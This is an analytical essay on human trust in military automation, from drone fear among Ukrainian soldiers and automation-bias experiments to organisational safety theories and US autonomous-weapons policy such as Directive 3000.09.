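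Most of these drones have a human pilot for most or all of the flight. When software takes over, it is often only for the final approach. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software then steers towards that part of the picture. This helps because the radio link often fails near the target, where a jammer or the ground may block the signal. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of relying on radio, so a person can fly them all the way. In an account published by the Pulitzer Center, a Ukrainian pilot flew one into a pipe and found two Russian soldiers hiding inside.

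A soldier on the ground can rarely tell how much of a drone's flight a person is controlling, and sometimes he can't even tell whose side it is on. Pilots over Iraq had much the same difficulty with friendly missiles. The type of control still matters to him, because a jammer may stop a radio-controlled drone but not one on a cable, and it may be too late to stop one whose software has locked on. The soldiers in the BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them* talked about sound, speed and being hunted, not software. Most of the evidence from Ukraine is therefore about fear of remotely piloted weapons, and it can't show whether people would fear a fully autonomous drone more.

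Speed explains much of the helplessness that soldiers describe. *Lessons Learned at the Interface of Medicine and Psychiatry* (Bonvie, Matta and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical speed of 37 miles an hour for smaller FPV drones and cites a builder's claim of more than 186 miles an hour for a fast one. If a soldier first hears a drone 200 metres away, it can reach him in about 12 seconds at the typical speed and in less than two and a half at the higher one. He can't outrun it at either speed, but 12 seconds may be enough to reach a nearby shelter.

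### What soldiers and clinicians report

Pavlo, a 30-year-old drone pilot who had returned to Kyiv after more than a year at the front, told the BBC that he could no longer hear bees or flies without starting to panic. Lawnmowers, motorcycles and air conditioners also reminded him of drones. He said he could take a second to check something he saw, but an unknown sound was different because responding to it at the front could save his life.

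Serhii Andriichenko, the chief psychiatrist at Kyiv's military hospital, calls this "droneophobia". He told the BBC that over the past year, most of his patients without physical wounds had mental injuries from being under drones. Some suddenly switched off the lights at home, moved away from windows or hid under furniture. Patients often remembered no trigger, but their wives said that an extractor fan or air conditioner had just come on.

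Bonvie and colleagues, American and Ukrainian clinicians, describe similar habits at the front and at home. Soldiers near the front keep looking up, listen for motors, and move in short bursts when the sound fades. Many won't wear tactical headphones because they might not hear a drone, and some refuse to ride in military vehicles. On leave, hundreds of miles away, they keep the curtains closed and push furniture to the edges of the room so that nothing blocks their way.

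Soldiers can develop a fear of drones without being injured by one. Oleksandr Dushakov, a ballet dancer who became a reconnaissance sergeant, served for nine months near Lyman, and no drone injured him. *Дронофобия*, a Bulgarian summary of an article in Le Monde, reports that he found fear of drones weaker than ordinary combat fear but more like an obsession. He asked for a rest in September 2024 and spent two months in hospital. Back in Kyiv, he panicked on his balcony during drone strikes and had to return for treatment. He later rejoined his unit and felt better there, where danger seemed natural.

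These accounts are not fully independent. Andriichenko treated Dushakov, spoke to both the BBC and Le Monde, and is one of the clinicians who wrote with Bonvie. Their paper describes one patient in detail and adds clinicians' observations, so it can't show how common the symptoms are. Drone phobia is also not a recognised diagnosis. Andriichenko and colleagues are still studying whether it differs from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas karavīriem novēro jaunu parādību*, a Latvian report on the same article.

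Bonvie and colleagues describe a patient whose case offers a little evidence that it might. Drones repeatedly bombed "Mr A", a 28-year-old soldier, as he lay wounded, and surgeons later amputated both his legs. Five months after the attack, he entered a specialised centre, where his treatment included medication, cognitive-behavioural therapy and swimming. When he left, he no longer met the criteria for PTSD but still had a marked fear of drones, especially in the early morning.

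Larger studies measure illness better, but they don't measure fear of drones any better. *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample* (Hyland, Shevlin and colleagues, 2025) reports clinical interviews with 590 Ukrainian soldiers at three hospitals and rehabilitation centres between November 2023 and May 2024. Of these soldiers, 67.4% were diagnosed with PTSD or complex PTSD, a form that also disturbs a person's emotions, self-image and relationships. That rate doesn't represent the whole army, because all the soldiers were patients and 349 of them were there because of intense stress reactions. The published measures did not include exposure to drones.

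Hyland and colleagues also found hypervigilance, or excessive watchfulness, in 69% of the soldiers, including 35% of those with neither diagnosis. Some of what a clinician records as a symptom may still be useful to a soldier who could soon be back under drones.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that most studies concern drone operators, with far less attention given to the people drones target. For example, all 39 Ukrainian veterans whom Veteran Hub (2026) interviewed this spring had worked with drones. Xue and colleagues nevertheless follow their description of the drone threat with a figure of 21.5% for complex PTSD among Ukrainian soldiers. Hyland and colleagues found the same rate, but the Hyland study can't show how much of it came from drones.

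Some confident claims about the drones' sound have even less evidence to support them. Farkas and Fazekas (2024), in *Psychological Impact of FPV Drone Sounds on the Battlefield*, recorded an FPV drone and found that its noise covered a wide range of frequencies. They write that the buzzing causes dread, helplessness and disorientation, but they did not test it on any listeners. The soldiers' accounts are better evidence that the sound frightens people, though those soldiers had learned to associate it with attack. A recording might have little effect on someone who had never been attacked.

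### When the fear protects

Nazar Bokhii, who commanded a small drone unit, was in a dugout about 5 kilometres from the front when his unit hit a Russian mortar. In his excitement, he ran outside without his usual pause to listen. A Russian drone was waiting nearby, and he lost both hands and his left eye in the explosion, injuries that a little more fear might have prevented.

At the front, it makes sense for a soldier to take cover at almost any buzz. By the earlier rule for comparing losses, even a small chance that the sound is a drone justifies this, since responding to a false alarm takes only a few seconds. In a quiet town far from the war, a buzz is nearly always a lawnmower, and the same response disrupts family life for almost no gain in safety. Few places in Ukraine are entirely safe from drones, however. Dushakov's panic on the balcony may have been out of proportion, but drones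 really were striking Kyiv. Kherson is within range of small drones, and the BBC reports that, according to the regional administration, Russian drone attacks killed at least 84 civilians in the region in the first part of 2025. A treatment that removed all fear of the sound would put people there in danger.

Fear can also harm soldiers by making them move at the wrong time. Bokhii said his unit used the drone's sound on purpose. The pilot hovered over a Russian soldier in a strong shelter until the man could no longer bear to wait and ran into the open, where he was easier to hit. Bokhii attributed this to people's need to do something to calm themselves. He was describing his enemies from above and may remember the tactic's successes better than its failures, so his account shows that it can work but not how often.

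Soldiers who watch and listen for drones can expose themselves to other dangers. Bonvie and colleagues point out that a soldier who keeps looking up may step on a mine. A soldier who refuses to wear headphones may hear a drone sooner but have worse communications or less hearing protection.

### Dispersal, vehicles and the wounded

According to Adevărul, whole units living under drones now move supplies in short stages, vary their routes, camouflage shelters from above and avoid gathering people or equipment in one place. A calm commander would order most of these measures, so they aren't evidence of fear. But they do make infantrymen's work harder. Heavy digging machines attract drones, so infantrymen dig by hand, and they carry loads and watch the sky on too little sleep.

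Refusing to ride in a vehicle may be a symptom or good judgement, depending on where the soldier is. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, quotes a Ukrainian serviceman who said in July 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk. Troops there brought supplies in on foot. Each vehicle had a 10 to 15% chance of being hit if 20 used the road each day, or 1 to 1.5% if 200 did. To compare driving with walking, a commander would also need to know the danger per load delivered on foot, because walking is slower and exposes people for longer.

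Wounded soldiers suffer most from the caution of others. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2025 that drones have made quick evacuation practically impossible on many parts of the front, because anyone who moves, even on foot, may come under attack within minutes. Mr A's comrades put tourniquets on his legs and then took cover. When they later tried to move him, a drone spotted them and dropped more munitions. Darkness finally helped him get out at nightfall, 14 hours after the attack. His comrades' fear matched the danger, and less fear might only have produced more casualties.

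The effect on morale is harder to establish. The Asia Business Daily's *"Can't See Well" Ukraine's Headache Over Soldiers Fleeing Drones in Fear* reported in 2024 that "drone phobia" was spreading among Ukrainian troops and that the threat had cut off some positions. The report was second-hand, and a dangerous route can cut off even a brave unit. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche* plausibly suggests that morale may suffer because soldiers under drones feel constantly watched, whereas those in earlier wars had quiet periods between spells of danger. The US Army paper *Drones Having Psychological Impact on Soldiers* adds that the fear can persist after the drone has gone. To separate fear from exhaustion, researchers would have to compare units with similar losses, sleep and time at the front but different exposure to drones.

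### Surrendering to a machine

Stories of soldiers surrendering to robots go back at least to 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to an American Pioneer drone. The drone was finding targets for a battleship's guns, and its crew were watching through its camera. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. The claim came from the brigade, which had good reason to publicise a success.

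People controlled the machines in both cases, so the soldiers were surrendering to a remote human enemy. The Iraqis also had reason to fear the battleship's shells, so their surrender is poor evidence that they feared the drone itself.

Trust becomes relevant to a soldier hunted by a drone when he tries to surrender, because he then depends on the operator to see his signal and hold fire. If software has taken over for the final approach, the drone may keep steering towards him even if he raises his hands. His survival could therefore depend on whether a person or software is steering, which he cannot tell from the ground.

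### Training against drones

In July 2026, newly mobilised Ukrainian recruits near Kharkiv were learning to shoot drones with shotguns. In *Dronophobie*, Deprez (2026) describes watching them fire at orange clay discs. One recruit's gun jammed, and he spent several seconds working the bolt to clear it. Unlike a clay disc, which follows a predictable arc, a real drone can turn. When an instructor flew an ordinary Mavic at an earlier session, few of the recruits had expected it to be so fast and agile. They had one day of anti-drone training left before a three-day march that served as their final test.

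Even a shotgun that works poorly against drones may ease a soldier's fear, because it gives him something to do besides run. But if he feels safer with it than he is, he may stay in the open to shoot when he should take cover. To tell whether the shotgun is helping recruits or making them overconfident, instructors would need to know how often recruits hit a manoeuvring drone and how many seconds they take to clear a jam.

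A panel covered in the Military Health System's *Beyond the battlefield* (2025) advised armies to simulate realistic stressors in training. Bonvie and colleagues caution that training offers only limited protection against drones as stealthy and precise as today's. They also suggest that anxiety may fade as people get used to the sound of drones. That would help soldiers who have to sit still in a shelter, but it could endanger them if they stop listening for drones before going outside.

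A useful exercise would therefore test what recruits do as well as how calm they feel. An instructor could hover an unarmed drone over a roofed trench and see who stays inside. On another day, the instructor could give the recruits good news, wait with the drone near the exit, and count how many stop to listen before they come out.

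## How training and organisation change the response

Training that corrects people's opinion of a machine may not change how they use it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a symbol, watched gauges and followed a map in a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

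The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

Yet they underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. If those estimates reflect their trust, they relied on the aid too much even though they trusted it too little. Lowering their opinion of it would not have addressed that over-reliance. The aid also helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Good training would keep that benefit while getting people to check.

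### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied training that exposed people to an automated aid's failures. In their experiment, 24 people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed each fault and recommended a repair. They could check a diagnosis against readings from the system before accepting it. During practice, some trainees saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. The researchers measured checking directly by recording which readings people looked at.

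The trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but the experiment was too small to detect a realistic fall in errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of participants, or about five people, followed it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five people came from the group that had seen no wrong diagnoses in training.

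*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment that tested a different failure, with 23 engineering students doing a similar task. For about half of them, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults during practice. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid failed to announce two of 14 faults and then misdiagnosed the last fault.

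| | Heard that the aid might fail | Also experienced missed faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings requested per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed faults made people watch the system more closely between alarms, and far fewer overlooked the first unannounced fault, but it had no visible effect on how they handled diagnoses. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses better but did not improve how they watched the system between alarms. People seem to have trusted the aid's alarm and its diagnoses separately. If crews also trust the functions of a weapon system separately, those who practise with false missile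 tracks may learn to question a label but still not notice that IFF has stopped working.

The groups performed almost equally well by the second unannounced fault, probably because one real failure had taught the other students to keep watching. The training's main benefit was therefore a better response to the first failure. In air defence, that response may matter most, because the first failure can kill an aircrew. But the students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until a crew went to war.

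Practice with wrong diagnoses can't explain the whole difference between the 74% who followed a wrong diagnosis here and the 21% who did so in the first experiment. Even if all five people who made the error in the first experiment came from an untrained group of 12, that group's error rate would have been only 42%.

Checking doesn't always prevent the error either. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 20% had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong. According to Manzey and colleagues, people can make this kind of error by not checking, by seeing the contrary evidence and dismissing it, or by looking at it without taking it in. Practice with failures mainly addresses the first. The coordinator on Vincennes may have failed to take in what his read-out showed, if he looked at it when he reported that the climbing airliner was descending.

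Failures also affected people more than good experience did in *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. The study varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. A few planned failures may therefore outweigh many hours of normal operation, which would make this training efficient but easy to overdo. The aid missed a fifth of the faults in the students' practice sessions. Crews who trained at that rate might distrust a weapon that fails once in a thousand uses, unless instructors told them the real rate.

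*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, even in experts. Prevention is a high standard, and 18% of the students who had practised with missed faults still overlooked the first one. The experiments still support training with planned failures, of the kind that Hawley's team proposed for Patriot crews and that MAX pilots now face in simulators. But if workload is the cause, relieving the officer who has to check altitudes of radio duties may help more than another course.

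### Making operators answerable

Commanders can also hold operators accountable for how they use a machine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with airline pilots on simulated flights and found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable behaved differently, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers students as well as commercial pilots, reports that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

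The second finding doesn't show that feeling accountable causes pilots to take more care. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check the instruments. The researchers could assign accountability at random, but not the feeling of it, which pilots brought with them or developed themselves. Professional pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little.

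In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held groups of students accountable for different things. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. Organisations therefore have to choose carefully what they hold people accountable for. If a Patriot unit grades its crews on how fast they complete a drill, it makes them accountable for speed, which competes with checking.

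### Displayed uncertainty, explanations and repair

A machine's display can also change how people judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

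This is good evidence that displaying uncertainty can improve the judgements people state. It doesn't show whether the display would make an operator cancel a launch, and the display can help only if the machine's confidence is reliable. The Tornado met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the computer might have displayed its false label with high confidence.

Alerts that tell drivers to pay attention have a doubtful record. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars with its Autosteer function. A software update made alerts more prominent and could suspend the function if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received a written summary but no training. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the function and the update. The update's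 effect was still unclear.

Explaining a machine's limits may also help less than fixing its mistake. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot built to compare an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. The trust estimate depends mainly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers. When trust appeared too high, the chatbot was supposed to offer an explanation. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, corrections narrowed the gap between the two estimates in all six cases where Ding and colleagues observed them.

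Six successes out of six is consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%, and the sessions were not a controlled comparison. The gap between the user's trust and the system's score can also narrow because trust falls or because the score rises. The score came from an observer's judgements, so the result doesn't establish that users became more careful.

Research on trust repair examines what a machine should do after it makes a mistake. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot made repeated mistakes. After three of them, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. That reaction may be sensible, because an apology gives no evidence that anyone has repaired the fault. A soldier who trusts a robot again because it apologised may be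 in more danger than one who stays wary.

Kalluri also ran computer simulations of teams of people and robots. Trust was highest, at 73.2 on the model's scale, in a scenario where only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, 38.2. These figures deserve little weight because no people took part and the paper gives two different counts for the studies in its main benchmark. But they illustrate why a higher trust score is a poor measure of successful repair. For the soldiers who had lost confidence in the SWORDS robots, seeing a repaired turret stay still through months of use would have been better evidence.

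### Two theories of dangerous organisations

The organisations that provide training also write the rules, move people between jobs and decide which faults to report. Researchers disagree about how safe such organisations can make a dangerous system.

High-reliability research began in the 1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including air traffic control centres and US aircraft carriers. The researchers found overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and authority that shifted in a crisis to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who saw danger had a duty to stop operations, and would not be punished if he was wrong.

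The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex, in his sense, means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Tightly coupled means that one step follows another too quickly for people to stop and think. Accidents in such a system may be rare, but Perrow called them "normal" because they come from its structure.

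Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact. He also saw a conflict in how to organise the work, since complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control and drilled responses. Patriot crews needed both, because they had to react within a minute and recognise a target that no drill had prepared them for.

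Both theories have implications for trust, though neither is mainly about it. If the high-reliability researchers are right, an organisation can keep trust calibrated by spreading news of every failure and letting the best-informed person overrule the machine. Errors should then become rarer with practice, even if the machine stays the same. If Perrow is right, trust can never be fully calibrated, because some failures come from combinations of events that nobody has seen before. A clean record and several safeguards would encourage overtrust, and the safest changes would be to simplify the system, slow it down or give it up.

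The cases partly support both. In Kuwait in 2003, nobody had told the battalion about the false tracks in Jordan, and in 2024 the new shift on Gettysburg did not know that IFF was failing. Better reporting of these known faults could have made them less dangerous without any change to the machines. High-reliability research explains these reporting failures well. But Gettysburg was guarding an aircraft carrier, the kind of ship that high-reliability researchers had studied as a model, and this is a difficulty for the theory. Its defenders can fairly answer that the cruiser had hardly practised with the group, but investigators can find some missing good practice after almost any accident.

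The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits Perrow's argument better. If Hawley's account is correct, the launchers' standby setting was meant as a safeguard, but when they were ordered off standby with the system in automatic mode, it fired a missile that nobody had decided to fire. The 737 MAX is a less clear case, because simply comparing the first sensor with the second would have kept MCAS off, so redundancy isn't always self-defeating.

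Auto-GCAS helps to separate the effects of Perrow's two properties, tight coupling and complexity. It is tightly coupled, because a pilot has no time to correct it, but its task is simple. Its good record fits his view that tight coupling is much less dangerous without complexity. The record also fits high-reliability research, because engineers tested the system for years and listened to pilots' complaints.

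Organisations can also manage similar machines in different ways. Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concluded that the Army's practices favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured human judgement. This supports the idea that policy and training affect reliance. It doesn't show which approach is safer, because the two services had different tasks and both shot down aircraft by mistake. A stronger test would follow similar units over several years and compare their near misses before and after a change in reporting or training.

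### Who takes the blame

After an accident, an organisation can learn about the whole system or look for a person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the operator nearest the machine, even if that operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

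The British Post Office, for example, prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches because of figures from faulty accounting software, despite substantial evidence of errors in the system. In effect, it found it easier to believe that hundreds of its managers were thieves than that its computer was wrong. The managers had to answer for the computer's figures, though they hadn't designed the system and couldn't repair it.

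The military cases fit the argument less well. Investigators cleared the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure of Vincennes's air-warfare officer withdrawn. The worker who died in Michigan in 1984 is a better example, because investigators stressed his own behaviour despite the gaps in his employer's barrier. Operators who work close to a machine can be blamed for its accidents, but some belong to an institution that protects them.

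Fear of blame can make an operator more or less willing to follow a machine. Suppose that a missed missile and a mistaken launch would each kill ten people. By the earlier rule, the air-defence operator should let the system fire if the track is more likely than not to be a missile. Now suppose that cancelling a correct launch would end her career, while nobody would blame her for following the computer. If she weighs a missed missile as though it would kill 40 people, her threshold for firing falls to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, and she will let the system fire at tracks that are probably friendly.

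If her superiors would instead blame her only for hitting a friendly aircraft, and she gives that error the same extra weight, the threshold rises to 80% and she will cancel launches she should allow. She may also leave the system off to avoid the decision, since nobody can then accuse her of misusing it. Fear of blame can make her either refuse to use the machine or rely on it too much, depending on which mistake her organisation punishes.

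This argument is inferred from incentives, and the cases offer little direct evidence for it. The Patriot officers who ignored 15 apparent missiles in April 2003 had good reason to distrust their screens, and Riggs's sources attributed their inaction to that distrust without mentioning blame. Researchers could test how much blame matters by giving crews the same ambiguous tracks in a simulator and changing only which mistake the crews would have to explain afterwards.

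A good reply to Elish is that personal responsibility makes people careful. The accountability experiments give this some support, particularly the one in which students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. An operator who knows that only the manufacturer will answer for a mistake has less reason to look at a second display. When a machine kills someone, the relatives may also reasonably want a human to answer for the death.

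Holding people responsible can improve only what they are able to do. The captain of Gettysburg had several pieces of information that should have identified the fighters as friendly, so it was fair to ask why he didn't use them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence besides a false label, and the threat of punishment would not have given them better information. The flight-deck rule on carriers holds sailors responsible for speaking up and protects them if they speak up and are wrong.

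### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense has tried to turn some of these ideas into rules with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so it appears to cover Patriot in automatic mode.

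The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, but that decision does little to protect a pilot whose flight the commander didn't expect.

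The rules require developers to test weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and to retest them after significant changes. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more instructions. Senior officials review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before units receive them, but the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from the review if they target objects and not people.

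The armed services also have to provide and periodically review training, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. Displays must be understandable to trained operators and show the weapon's status. If the services had enforced such rules in 2003, they would have had to deal with Patriot's false tracks and the confusion over its modes. But understanding a machine's limits isn't enough, as it wasn't for the students who knew that their aid could be wrong. The directive leaves training methods to the services, which can meet its requirement with lectures or with planned failures.

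In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, which call for clear human responsibility, explainable systems, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are broader than the American directive because they apply to all military AI, including software that suggests targets. But they don't set up an approval process, and each member has to turn them into its own rules. The American directive is easier to enforce because it requires particular officials to approve particular weapons.

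Directive 3000.09 probably remains in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions of autonomous weapons, which nobody could agree on. Other policies are changing faster. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets and now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would be a move from semi-automatic to supervised operation.

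The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the guidance, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian report on the same story, the guidance also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The experiments with automated aids suggest that this warning will have little effect unless people also practise catching errors and have time to check for them.

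Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also focused mainly on time in a memo on counter-drone weapons that he signed on 28 September 2026. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is sound reasoning, since troops can die while officials study a weapon that could defend them. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The effect of this rule will depend largely on whether moving a weapon from an empty desert to a busy airfield counts as a new use.

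Two days later, Hegseth announced plans for a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's 12th combatant command according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). It could keep experienced operators in their jobs for longer and collect failure reports from every service, as high-reliability researchers would recommend. Under the counter-drone memo, delivering a weapon doesn't count as a success until trained people can use it safely. To apply that standard, the new command could make a weapon fail during an exercise and record whether its crew notices.
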